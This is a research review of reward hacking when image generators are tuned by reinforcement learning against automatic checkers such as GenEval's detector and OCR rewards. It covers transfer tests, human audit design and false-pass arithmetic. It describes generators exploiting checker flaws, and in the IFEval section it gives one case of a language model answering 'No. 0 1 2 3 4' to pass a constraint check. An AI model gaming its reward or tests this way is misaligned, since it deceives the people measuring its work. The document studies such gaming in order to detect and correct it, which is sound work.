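Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on this task from 59% to 92% with the KL penalty and to 93% without it. DeQA ended at 4.06 with the penalty and 3.66 without it. Leaving out the penalty did less harm than in GenEval training, perhaps because, as *GDRO* suggests, correcting a few letters changes a picture less than moving or adding objects.

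Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, got a worse result with the KL penalty than Liu and colleagues did. Without the penalty, Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3 from 58% to 91%, but human raters preferred the original model's images for aesthetics and quality. Adding the penalty limited accuracy to 80%. They say the penalty's strength is hard to set because too much blocks learning and too little does not protect the images, which may explain why the two results differ.

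*GDRO* shows how an OCR reward can change the form of text that was already right. One of its images has the correct words at a slant, but the OCR program misread them and gave 0.50. Flow-GRPO learned to draw large, straight letters, and the corresponding image earned the full 1. A person would accept the text in both images, so the extra reward comes from the program accepting correct text more often. In another image, the lettering turned a map into a giant banner, and the map elements were lost.

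The researchers also asked 21 people to compare images for 20 prompts. About 83% of the votes on text accuracy were ties between the three tuned versions, although the OCR program had scored two of them at 87% and the third at 95%. The version at 95% won only 8% of the votes for quality, against 33% for the untrained FLUX.1. The quality result is clear, but the ties are weaker evidence, because an eight-point difference in the average could come from a few images, and most of the 20 comparisons would be ties anyway.

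The prompts in this task usually describe a whole scene, such as a highway with a billboard and rolling hills behind it. If the hills disappear, the image no longer matches the prompt. UnifiedReward's rating for agreement with the prompt rose from 3.26 to 3.29 when the OCR score reached 87%, then fell to 3.12 at 95%. The same loss of scenery did not change the GenEval rating, because GenEval's prompts never include scenery.

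OCR programs can pass text that is wrong. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways this happens. A program may use language patterns it has learned to correct a malformed word, so that a letter with a missing stroke counts as the intended letter. It may also skip text that is too blurred or distorted to read. Skipping a blurred letter in a requested word lowers the reward. But if the image contains the requested words plus a line of gibberish, skipping the gibberish gives the image full marks.

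Zhu and colleagues tested this with a large set of generated images in which annotators had marked the malformed characters. They report that OCR programs and leading vision-language models almost entirely failed to notice these characters, with only a few models, including GPT-5, showing a rudimentary ability to do so. This is strong evidence that the checkers accept malformed text, but weaker evidence that training makes such text more common. Showing that would require comparing the share of malformed words among accepted images before and after a training run.

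### Damage the checker ignores and errors it accepts

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists oversaturated colours, artificial textures, grid patterns, distorted shapes and a loss of variety as symptoms of reward hacking in image generators. Almost everything researchers have reported about generators trained on GenEval is of this kind. The checker does not measure these flaws, so its results on object counts and positions can still be correct.

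Images that pass despite wrong counts or positions would show that a generator had learned the checker rather than the task, but there is little evidence of this. The two well-documented cases of wrong output passing involve checkers other than object detectors. In one, a vision-language model accepted lettering in place of the right number of objects. In the other, text-recognition models missed broken letters. Both cases show that a reward can favour wrong images, but not how often an object detector would pass them.

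The duplicated and merged objects that Hong and colleagues found come closest. If two bears share one outline, the detector might return a single box, and the picture would pass as one bear. It is uncertain whether people would count one deformed bear or two. Under the rules Kamath and colleagues gave their annotators, a dog with two faces is one badly drawn dog. Hong and colleagues asked which images were distorted but did not ask people to count the objects.

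Most of these papers, including Liu and colleagues', looked for reward hacking with measures of image quality, which cannot reveal a wrong count. The lack of reported cases is therefore poor evidence that reward hacking is rare. The low false-pass rate Bhatnagar measured is better evidence, though it came from a detector that was not used in training.

GenEval's rules suggest that false passes are more likely in counting than in position. If the detector misses one giraffe or merges two into one box, five giraffes are counted as four, and nothing else in the checker would catch the mistake. The checker compares positions by simple arithmetic, so a bench on the wrong side of a bear would pass only if the detector labeled something else in a suitable place as a "bench" or "bear". That probably happens less often, so false passes are a weaker explanation for the rise in position scores than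 for the rise in counting scores.

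## Transfer tests: new objects, new counts, new checkers

A transfer test measures how much of a tuned generator's improvement remains under conditions that differ from those of its training. The conditions it changes determine which explanations of the improvement it can rule out.

| What changes | Example | What a surviving gain rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Only the particular prompts | Four handbags in the test, three in training | Memorised prompts |
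| The wording | "Four giraffes drinking beside a jeep" | A skill tied to GenEval's sentence patterns |
| The objects | Zebras, after training without any | Habits learned separately for each object |
| The counts | Five objects, after training on two to four | A separate layout learned for each number |
| The checker | The same images, judged by another program | Errors peculiar to the training checker |
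| Prompts and checker together | A different benchmark | Several of these at once |

If a gain survives a transfer test, the explanation in the last column can't account for the part that survived. A smaller gain doesn't prove that the original score was inflated, because the new task may be harder.

Papers on GenEval training often change only the specific prompts between training and testing. *GuidanceNFT* (2026), for example, describes its test prompts as held out, and it uses GenEval's checker for both the reward and the test score.

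Nobody appears to have tested wording alone by rephrasing GenEval's prompts for a tuned generator while keeping the objects, counts and checker the same. The nearest evidence is the small rise in ImageReward on DrawBench prompts, which may partly reflect better-looking images.

### New objects

Liu and colleagues trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts that used only 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes, then tested it on the other 20. The last column of the table gives the gains from their main run, in which all 80 classes could appear in training.

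| Task | Unseen objects, before | Unseen objects, after | Gain | Gain in the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 26% | 84% | 58 | 75 |
| Counting | 53% | 86% | 33 | 45 |
| Attribute binding | 47% | 77% | 30 | 34 |
| Two objects | 73% | 94% | 21 | 21 |
| Colours | 87% | 97% | 10 | 11 |
| Single object | 96% | 100% | 4 | 2 |
| Overall | 64% | 90% | 26 | 32 |

About four-fifths of the overall gain carried over. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different training and test prompts, but the result makes it unlikely that the generator learned its layouts object by object. It also limits how much of the score could come from quirks of particular labels. For example, learning which bears the detector labels as bears and which it labels as teddy bears would not help a generator score better on suitcases.

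The test is much less informative about the detector in general. The 20 "unseen" objects were new only to the reinforcement learning. All 80 classes come from COCO, so the detector had already learned them from photographs. A habit that makes any object easier to detect, such as leaving wide gaps between objects, would work for the unseen ones too.

*dFlowGRPO* (2026) repeated the 60-to-20 split with a different algorithm and generator, FUDOKI, which builds images from discrete units instead of continuous values. On unseen objects, the overall score rose from 56% to 77%, position from 32% to 71% and counting from 66% to 82%. Transfer to new objects therefore also occurs outside Stable Diffusion. However, FUDOKI ran without classifier-free guidance both before and after training, so some of its gain may only replace what guidance would have provided, as in the runs that started from 24%.

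### New numbers

Counting is a stricter test, because a generator that had learned one fixed layout for "four" could not reuse it for "six". Liu and colleagues trained a generator on counts of two to four and tested it on five and six. Its score rose from 13% to 48%, a large gain, but only about half of the 95% that their main run reached on counts of two to four.

In the GARDO paper, He et al. trained on one to nine objects and tested on ten and eleven, where the base model almost always failed. They compared several strengths of the KL penalty with their own method, GARDO. It applies the penalty only to images with suspiciously high rewards and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

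| Training | One to nine objects | Ten | Eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Strong KL penalty | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| Weaker KL penalty | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No KL penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

(Every trained version had 2,000 steps.)

The drop from 77% to 28% exaggerates how sharply accuracy falls at the edge of the training range, because the 77% is an average that includes easy requests for one or two objects. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 100% for one object, an average of 77% over one to nine objects would imply 54% for nine, and extending the line would give about 48% for ten and 43% for eleven. The measured scores are well below that, so on this rough model the usual difficulty of larger numbers explains only part of the drop.

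One reading is that the generator gained a real but limited skill. Training never rewarded it for producing ten objects, yet it went from almost never passing to passing more than a quarter of the time. It is also hard to make a detector miscount by much. The detector will return exactly ten confident boxes labelled "giraffe" only if the picture has roughly ten things that look like giraffes, since most of the errors described earlier, such as missing an animal or merging two, change the count by one or two.

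The other reading is that the generator learned to lay objects out in a way that suits the detector, which would help at any number. Errors of one or two also matter more as the count rises. Suppose that each object in a picture has the same chance p of getting a box above the confidence threshold, independently of the others, and that the detector adds no surplus boxes. A correct picture of n objects then passes with probability pⁿ. A wrong picture with one object too many passes when the detector misses exactly one, which has probability

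(n + 1)·pⁿ·(1 − p)

| Chance of detecting each object | Four drawn for "four" | Five drawn for "four" | Ten drawn for "ten" | Eleven drawn for "ten" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 89% | 13% | 74% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% | 33% | 35% | 38% |

(The last four columns give the share of such pictures that pass.)

In the bottom row, a picture of eleven passes as ten more often than a picture of ten does. This happens whenever (n + 1)(1 − p) is greater than 1, which means a detection rate below about 91% for a request for ten and below 80% for a request for four. Higher counts therefore need a higher detection rate, but the rate probably falls in crowded scenes because the objects are smaller and overlap more. A generator trained on eight or nine objects could then learn to add one extra, and it would do the same when asked for ten.

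By the same arithmetic, the 28% score is consistent with very different true accuracies. If the checker passed no wrong pictures and detected 97% of objects, 38% of the pictures would be correct. At a detection rate of 90%, the share would be 80%. If the checker did pass wrong pictures, both figures could be much lower.

Removing the weaker KL penalty raised the score on trained counts by 21 points but barely changed the scores for ten and eleven objects. If the generator had learned to space objects widely in general, those scores should have risen too, unless it had run out of room in the frame. The 21-point gain therefore looks more like practice with particular numbers than a general trick for the detector. GARDO reached the same 77% on trained counts but scored ten points higher on ten objects, so the score on trained counts does not determine how well the skill transfers to new counts.

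I think limited skill explains most of the rise at ten and eleven, because it is hard to see how a generator could pass so often without drawing at least roughly the right number. People could count the objects in a few hundred of the passing pictures to find out how often the number is exactly right.

### A checker from outside the training loop

A held-out checker is one that was not used to train or choose the model. Rescoring the same images with one is the most direct automatic test for errors specific to the training checker, provided the two don't make the same mistakes. If a wrong picture passes one detector because a giraffe is half hidden, a second detector may well miss the giraffe too.

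An unreliable held-out checker also makes real gains look smaller. If it passes a fraction a of correct images and a fraction b of incorrect ones, and both rates stay the same before and after training, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by a − b. With rates of 80% and 20%, a true improvement of 20 points is measured as 12 points. So a smaller gain under a new checker is not in itself a sign of exploitation.

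*GDRO* supplies some evidence of this kind for GenEval training. As the GenEval reward rose, the separate judge UnifiedReward tended to rate agreement with the prompt higher. *GDRO* excludes this rating from its "corrected score" for GenEval, on the grounds that it rises with the degree of reward hacking. That makes sense for a score meant to track the loss of image quality. But the rating would also be expected to rise if the generator had become better at following prompts, so readers interested in that question have reason to include it. The rating covers agreement with the whole prompt, though, so it doesn't show whether counting improved.

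Other researchers have reversed the test by training a generator without GenEval's checker and then using that checker to score it. The generator therefore can't have adapted to the detector's outputs during training.

*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to criticise images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 and rewrite the prompt to address each fault. The generator was then trained to make its output from the original prompt closer to its output from the rewritten one. Its GenEval score rose from 75% to 81% with a critic from the Qwen family and to 88% with the stronger GPT-5.6-Luna. Gemini, a third model, judged that the images met 95.3% of the individual requirements before training and 98.8% after training with the stronger critic. The GenEval score can therefore rise by 13 points without using GenEval's detector for training, and in this case Gemini's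 results also suggest that the images improved.

*PE-OPSD* (2026) reports that letting a language model expand the prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator used in Flow-GRPO, raised the detector's position score from 22% to 60% without any training. A version trained to reproduce this benefit from the short prompt reached 70%. This is a gain of 47 points without any reward from GenEval's checker, compared with 75 points in Flow-GRPO.

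Counting barely improved, from 61% to 63% with either approach. An expanded prompt can help with layout by describing where each object goes, but it can't make a generator count. The result shows that better instructions alone can produce much of the position gain, but it provides little evidence about counting. It also doesn't prove that Flow-GRPO's gain has the same source.

A milder form of the test keeps the generator unchanged and uses one checker to choose among its images. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) found that searching for images that satisfied Grounded SAM, a rule-based checker built on a detector, also improved scores from other judges. The paper suggests that such a checker is harder to over-optimise because its score stops at 1 once an image meets every spatial requirement. GenEval's reward has the same ceiling. But search only selects from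 images the generator can already produce, whereas training can make rare images common, including those a detector misreads.

### New prompts and a new checker: T2I-CompBench++

Liu and colleagues also tested their main GenEval-tuned model, which scored 95%, on *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), a benchmark that differs from GenEval in nearly every way. It has 1,000 prompts in each of eight categories, with 300 per category set aside for testing. The prompts include objects outside COCO's 80 and relations that GenEval lacks, such as "in front of". Many follow fixed patterns, but others are worded more freely, such as "A room with blue curtains and a yellow chair".

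Three kinds of program score the images. UniDet, an object detector, supplies the bounding boxes used to score spatial relations and numbers of objects. BLIP-VQA, a question-answering model, scores colour, shape and texture. It answers a separate question about each object, such as "a green bench?", and the score is the product of its probabilities for "yes". Liu and colleagues' scores for actions and other non-spatial relations look like CLIPScores, the measure that the benchmark's paper found most suitable.

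| Category | Checker | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D-spatial | UniDet | 0.285 | 0.545 | +0.26 |
| Numeracy | UniDet | 0.593 | 0.675 | +0.08 |
| 3D-spatial | UniDet and a depth estimator | 0.374 | 0.447 | +0.07 |
| Shape | BLIP-VQA | 0.567 | 0.613 | +0.05 |
| Colour | BLIP-VQA | 0.799 | 0.838 | +0.04 |
| Texture | BLIP-VQA | 0.734 | 0.724 | −0.01 |
| Non-spatial | probably CLIPScore | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.00 |

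The score for 2D spatial relations nearly doubled. UniDet computes this score, whereas GenEval's detector supplied the reward, so an image that passed only because of a labelling error peculiar to GenEval's detector would probably fail here.

The two detectors are not fully independent, though. *Simple multi-dataset detection* (2021) describes training UniDet on COCO and two other large photograph collections, Objects365 and OpenImages. The extra data gives it about 700 object labels and more varied examples. It also shows how much what a detector learns to recognize as an object depends on its training data. An "oven" in COCO includes the cooktop, while in Objects365 it is just the front door. But UniDet still learned from photographs, and like any detector that returns boxes, it can miss hidden objects or merge overlapping ones.

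The position rules resemble each other as well. In *T2I-CompBench++*, the first object is to the left of the second if

x₁ < x₂ and |x₁ − x₂| > |y₁ − y₂|

where x and y are the centres of the boxes, and if the overlap between the boxes is less than a tenth of the area they cover together. GenEval's rule demands a horizontal gap in proportion to the widths of the boxes but ignores height differences. A generator that places two objects far apart at the same level satisfies both rules, whether it learned to do so because people would call the result correct or because a detector handles it well.

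The 3D category is a small check on whether the generator merely learned to separate objects. Its "in front of" prompts require the objects' boxes to overlap by more than half, so an image with widely spaced objects would fail. The score rose by seven points, although GenEval has no such prompts. Part of the rise may come from both objects appearing more often.

The numeracy score is harder to interpret because it gives partial credit. An image earns half the points if the named objects are present and the other half if their numbers are right. If every object had been present both before and after training, the share of correct counts would have risen from 19% to 35%. If objects were sometimes missing before, some of the gain comes from drawing those objects rather than from counting better. In either case, the improvement is much smaller than the 45-point gain on GenEval's counting task.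 A somewhat smaller gain was to be expected, because the numeracy prompts ask for up to eight objects, often of several kinds, as in "one pear and three knives".

BLIP-VQA, the more independent checker, shows only small gains. Liu and colleagues had trained the model on colour, and its colour score rose four points, compared with 34 on GenEval's own two-colour task. The base model already scored 80% on colour under BLIP-VQA, which left less room for improvement. Shape, which was not trained, rose slightly more than colour, and texture fell one point. Differences this small could be partly chance, so they don't show that the model became generally better or worse at following descriptions.

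Together, the scores are good evidence that the position skill extends beyond GenEval's objects, wording and detector, but weaker evidence for counting. They can't show how many of GenEval's points are real, because a benchmark with different rules and error rates doesn't share its scale.

### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues built the 800 prompts in GenEval 2 from atoms, their name for the separately checkable parts of a prompt: an object, an attribute, a relation or a number. There are 100 prompts at each length from three to ten atoms. "Two metal toys" has three atoms, and "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten.

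The vocabulary has 40 objects; 18 colours, materials and patterns; nine relations; and the numbers two to seven. Half of the objects are not in COCO. The relations include verbs such as "chasing", which a checker could not verify by comparing bounding boxes.

People marked each atom in each image as right or wrong. One person judged each image, after a pilot on 200 images in which three people agreed completely 91% of the time. The sample covered half of the benchmark. Six of the generators also received longer, rewritten prompts.

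| Generator | Whole prompts correct | Whole prompts, longer prompts | Atoms correct | Atoms, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.5% | – | 33.7% | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 4.3% | – | 45.3% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 14.0% | 15.8% | 64.5% | 69.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 14.3% | 19.0% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Flux.1-dev | 15.3% | 29.5% | 67.0% | 80.4% |
| Bagel | 16.0% | 22.3% | 71.7% | 76.8% |
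| Qwen-Image | 26.8% | 35.8% | 82.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 31.0% | 32.3% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

Scores for whole prompts are low mostly because every atom in a prompt must be correct. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being correct, a three-atom prompt would succeed 62% of the time and a ten-atom prompt 20%. The average over the benchmark would be 38%, close to Qwen-Image's measured 35.8%. Accuracy varied by type of requirement, however, and Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but got their relative positions right only 60%.

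People judged about 95% of Qwen-Image's pictures correct on GenEval's longer prompts and only 35.8% on those of GenEval 2. A generator can be nearly perfect on short prompts and still fail on most long ones, so if a GenEval-tuned model scored low on GenEval 2, that would not show that its 95% GenEval score was false. It would be more useful to compare the base and tuned models on the same prompts, starting with the three- and four-atom ones.

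No comparison of this kind appears to have been published, and none of the eight generators in the table is known to have been tuned on GenEval. Wu and colleagues report results on both benchmarks but trained a separate version for each. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trains on GenEval 2 directly, so the benchmark's scoring method serves as the reward rather than as an outside test.

The missing experiment would take little compute by the standards of the field, since it needs only one existing tuned model and no further training. The benchmark includes an automatic scorer, which asks the open model Qwen3-VL one question per atom and combines the probabilities of the right answers. Its scores on whole prompts are too high (22.8% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, compared with 14.3% from people), but its design is quite different from that of the checker used to train the generator.

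### When the checker is exact

When a gain shrinks on new prompts, a faulty detector is only one possible reason. Language models allow a comparison without a detector. IFEval, a benchmark for following precise instructions, uses 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. A program that counts words avoids the errors a detector can make when one object blocks another.

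Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether the skill extends to other constraints. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Many 2025 models scored above 80% on IFEval, but leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's small set of constraints.

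The gap alone doesn't establish this, because IFBench's constraints were deliberately chosen to be difficult. The training experiments are more informative. In these, several language models were trained by group-relative reinforcement learning on IFEval's constraints plus 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench.

| Model | IFEval, before | IFEval, after | IFBench, before | IFBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
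| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

This is partial transfer. Scores on unseen constraints rose by more points than scores on familiar ones, but they ended far lower. *Light-IF* (2025) also reports successful transfer to IFBench after training on a limited set of constraints, but its method combines several kinds of training, so the transfer may not be due to reinforcement learning.

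Two variations on the experiment do show narrow learning. In one, Pyatkin and colleagues kept the 29 new constraints and added between five and 25 of IFEval's. Adding all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number added affected IFBench scores much less, so practice with IFEval's constraints mainly helped with those same constraints.

The second variation closely resembles the counting tests. The constraints were the same in training and testing, but the numbers in them came from different ranges. For example, a model might be trained on upper limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of one to 20. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. So a model's skill can weaken outside the range of numbers it was trained on,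 even when the program that rewards it counts perfectly. The drop at ten and eleven objects in the GARDO experiment could have the same cause and need not involve the detector.

Exact checkers can fail too, because a program can check a constraint perfectly while ignoring the rest of the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers. It answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check.

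They then trained models in five configurations on IFEval's constraints and the 29 new ones. The skill carried over to IFBench's unseen constraints, where average success rose from 27% to 45%, but a language model's ratings of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. On three further benchmarks, which use written criteria instead of code and assess more than constraint following, the trained models beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

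## Human audits of a tuned model

In a human audit, people judge whether each image that the training checker has already marked matches its prompt. This is the most direct way to find out how many of a tuned generator's passing images are correct. It also measures the acceptance rate a and the false-pass rate b, which can't be calculated from the score alone.

### Why earlier agreement does not carry over

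A checker's agreement with people is an average over the images in the study. If a detector always misses a giraffe behind a tree, and one picture in a hundred contains such a giraffe, the error lowers agreement by at most one percentage point. Once training makes those pictures common, the same error can lower agreement far more. The GenEval audits of 2023 and 2025 can't show this effect because they included no generator known to have trained on the checker.

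Newer rewards have the same gap in their validation. *SpatialReward* (2026) introduces a reward for spatial relations and compares its verdicts with human "correct" or "incorrect" labels on 500 images from GPT-4o. Good agreement on those images is a reason to start training with the reward, but it is weak evidence that the reward will accurately judge images from a different generator after thousands of updates.

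Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Space Right*, report that generators trained with rules like GenEval's kept improving on prompts like those used in training, but their results on other prompts eventually fell below the untrained model's. They blame this partly on the rules, which become unreliable when one object hides another. Flow-GRPO's gains on T2I-CompBench++ show that this decline isn't inevitable, but overlapping objects deserve attention in an audit.

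### The steps of an audit

1. Generate images from the base model and the tuned model with the same prompts, seeds and sampler settings. Zhang and Liu did this with the released Flow-GRPO model, so training was the only difference between the two images in each pair.
2. Run the training checker on every image and store its verdicts. Then draw four separate random samples: passes and failures from the base model, and passes and failures from the tuned model.
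3. Mix the samples, and hide from the judges which model made each image and what the checker decided.
4. Ask for an exact count before showing the prompt. The judge sees only "How many giraffes are there?" and writes down a number. Someone who knows that the prompt asked for four may settle an unclear case as four.
5. Show the prompt and ask separately whether the image matches it and whether the objects are well formed. Kamath and colleagues used the same pair of questions.
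6. Give each image to three judges and take the majority answer. Fix a rule in advance for counts on which all three differ. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, had three people label 600 images, and in six countable ones no two of them gave the same number.

If the tuned model scores 95%, only about 110 images fail in a normal GenEval run. Collecting 400 failures would therefore require about 8,000 images, or 15 per prompt. The samples should also be split equally among the six tasks, because the overall score weights them equally.

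Recording the counts lets auditors apply either GenEval's official rule or the training reward's stricter rule afterwards. With only yes-or-no answers, an audit would mix the two standards, because each judge would choose which one to apply.

The instructions also need to specify which meanings of the words in the prompts are acceptable. For "a black kite and a green bear", Zhang and Liu found that the generator draws the kite as a bird of prey, which the detector never accepts. Judges who followed the dictionary would accept the bird, since "kite" can mean either a bird or a toy. If the instructions allowed only the toy, the human labels would reflect the same narrow definition the detector uses.

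Even when the model's name is hidden, experienced judges may learn to recognise images from tuned models, which often have plain backgrounds. Asking judges for the object count first limits the resulting bias, since their general impression of the picture then has less influence on their answers.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the two scores. Suppose judges find that 5% of the base model's passes are wrong and 25% of its failures are right. For the tuned model, they find that 15% of the passes are wrong and 60% of the failures are right. If w is the share of passes that are wrong and r is the share of failures that are right, the true correctness rate is

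q = S·(1 − w) + (1 − S)·r

For the base model this gives 0.63 × 0.95 + 0.37 × 0.25 = 69.1%. For the tuned model it gives 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 83.8%. The other two rates follow from the same numbers:

a = S·(1 − w)/q and b = S·w/(1 − q)

| Per 10,000 images | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and passed | 5,985 | 8,075 |
| Wrong but passed | 315 | 1,425 |
| Correct but failed | 925 | 300 |
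| Wrong and failed | 2,775 | 200 |
| Score (S) | 63% | 95% |
| True correctness rate (q) | 69.1% | 83.8% |
| Acceptance rate (a) | 86.6% | 96.4% |
| False-pass rate (b) | 10.2% | 87.7% |

The score rose by 32 points and true correctness by about 15. The table also shows where the other 17 points came from. Wrong images that passed went up by about 11 in 100, and correct images that failed went down by about 6 in 100. (The three-part formula used earlier divides the 32 points differently, because it works with the rates a and b instead of with numbers of images.)

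Overall agreement would hardly reveal the problem. The checker agrees with the judges on 88% of the base model's images and 83% of the tuned model's, and GenEval was validated in 2023 with the same 83% figure. But nearly all of the tuned model's images pass the checker, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, falls from 0.72 to 0.12.

Li and colleagues trained a detector to count phones, chairs and traffic lights in generated images. Its overall score was within five points of the human score, but its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.016 because it was too strict on phones and chairs and far too lenient on traffic lights.

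The invented tuned model is also much worse than the only measured one. Bhatnagar's separate detector passed 9.4% of the Flow-GRPO model's wrong images, compared with 87.7% in the invented example. If only 2% of the invented model's passing images were wrong, its true correctness rate would be 96%, slightly above its score.

### How many labels it takes

If judges label 400 of the tuned model's passes and find 15% wrong, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

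1.96·√(0.15 × 0.85/400) = 3.5 points

With 400 labels in each of the four samples, the margin of error is about 3.3 points for the tuned model's q and 2.1 for the base model's. The rise in true correctness would then be 15 points, give or take about 4, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a rise of 32.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the tuned model's passes, because its failures make up only 5% of its images. Moving 300 labels from those failures to the passes would reduce the margin for its q from 3.3 points to 2.6. If judges found no wrong images among 400 passes, the true share of wrong passes would very probably be below 1%.

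A sample of 400 is too small to judge each task separately, because it would contain about 67 images per task, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points for each. Counting and position account for most of the rise in the score, so each should have its own sample of 400.

### What people have judged so far

No published audit appears to have compared the training checker's results on a GenEval-tuned generator's images with human labels of counts and positions. Zhang and Liu scored more than 180,000 images with the training detector but had people score none of them, which they list as a limitation. Bhatnagar's human labels come closest to such an audit, but they test a different detector from the one used for the rewards.

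Other human evaluations of generators trained by reinforcement learning asked about preference or quality. In the study by Mao and colleagues, twelve experts compared pairs of images on aesthetics, quality and alignment with the prompt. One set of pairs compared Flow-GRPO, trained on PickScore, with its base model, Stable Diffusion 3. The experts rated Flow-GRPO's image quality lower. They also preferred the base model to the version trained to draw legible text.

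Mao and colleagues' method, Adv-GRPO, keeps retraining the reward model to tell reference images from generated ones. It beat Flow-GRPO in 70.0% of comparisons on quality with PickScore and in 85.3% on aesthetics with the text reward. It is hard to tell how reliable these percentages are, because the main text reports 12,000 judgments while the appendix describes 100 questions with three experts each, which makes 300.

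None of these generators had trained on GenEval's reward. The alignment question also has experts compare two images rather than judge whether each is correct. If one image shows five giraffes and the other shows seven, an expert asked about "four giraffes" will probably choose the first, although both are wrong. If both show four, the expert must still pick one, so a method can win or lose without any difference in accuracy.

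*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), which trains a generator with written scoring rules, has the same limitation. For each of 20 prompts, thirty people chose the best of four images, one from each of four versions of the generator. The new method won 44.8% of the choices, well above the 25% expected by chance. The paper gives a margin of about 4 points, roughly what 600 independent choices would produce. But 20 prompts are a small sample, and one method may do better on some of them, so the uncertainty about new prompts is larger.

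The votes on text accuracy in *GDRO* come closer to a test of correctness, but they concerned letters, not counts or positions.

### Cost

An audit of four samples of 400 images, with three judges per image, needs 4,800 judgments. This would cost about $2,900 at the 60 cents per annotation that Ghosh and colleagues paid in 2023. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) paid their annotators £13.20 an hour for *GenOlympiad*, a benchmark of 801 unusually hard prompts. At half a minute per judgment, the audit would take 40 hours and cost about £530 at that rate, before fees. Kamath and colleagues collected nearly five times as many judgments for their study of GenEval.

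### Disagreement among judges

In Li and colleagues' set of 600 images, annotators agreed more often on counts than on which images were countable. Each pair agreed on whether an image was countable 90% to 96% of the time. When both considered an image countable, they gave the same count at least 98% of the time.

Traffic lights caused much of the trouble because FLUX.2-dev often drew several signal heads on one pole, and the rules rejected images where the number of traffic lights was unclear. Only 16% of its traffic-light images were countable, compared with 88% of Qwen-Image's. A tuned generator that draws two bears with a shared outline would create the same difficulty, and a detector might go wrong on exactly those images. An audit should therefore offer "can't tell" as an answer and calculate q twice, counting the doubtful images first as correct and then as wrong. If the two results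 are far apart, the audit is inconclusive.

Position raises a different problem, since an object can be behind another in the scene and above it in the flat picture. Under Kamath and colleagues' instructions, either reading counts, while GenEval's checker uses only the flat picture. Asking judges about each reading separately distinguishes the detector's mistakes from differences in definition. Cases where the readings differ may be fairly rare, since Li and colleagues' single annotator reached a clear verdict on 390 of 400 images for GenEval's position prompts.

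Judges also make mistakes, which can look like exploitation. If they wrongly reject 3% of correct images, they will mark about 12 of 400 correct passes as wrong. The base model's passes provide a baseline for this, because the same people judge them under the same rules. In the invented example, the tuned model's 15% should therefore be compared with the base model's 5% rather than with zero.

### Whether a question-answering judge can stand in

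Hu and colleagues' agreement study gives the best case for replacing human raters with an automatic judge. Their judge, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers questions about each image. They recruited 41 people to answer 365 of the same questions about images from five generators. Three people answered each question without seeing the generator's name or the judge's answers. The judge's final pass-or-fail results matched the human majority in 95.3% of cases.

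That result depends on how the judge works. On 117 questions that needed visual evidence, such as the number of objects in a crowded picture, the judge agreed with people only 68.4% of the time when asked directly. Agreement rose to 91.5% when it first drew boxes or lines on the image, checked their placement and left the counting or measuring to a fixed program. Tan and colleagues also gave their judge tools for tasks such as object detection and depth estimation. It was 95.1% accurate on their own test of spatial judgments, ahead of a model about 40 times its size.

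Hu and colleagues also report the two kinds of error separately. The judge passed 174 of the 187 cases that people passed (93%) and only 4 of the 178 that people failed (2%). This strictness helps to find wrong images among the passes, but with those error rates, the judge would mark about 21% of the invented tuned model's passes as wrong when the true share is 15%.

The Rogan–Gladen formula could correct the 21%, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same on tuned images. Checking that requires human labels of tuned images, which the automatic judge was supposed to replace. Hu and colleagues leave out a task when the judge can't place its boxes, for instance because objects overlap, but an audit needs to include those images.

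Asking several models doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1 agreed with one another on 97% to 98% of the 365 questions. If each model's answers matched people's 95.3% of the time and the models' errors were independent, any two would agree on only about 91%, so they seem to share many of their errors.

A model may be good enough to replace a human in judging images for GenEval's position prompts. Three open Qwen3.5 models agreed with Li and colleagues' annotator on about 95% to 96% of the 390 images, although the weaker Gemma 3n's pass rates were 12 to 22 percentage points too high.

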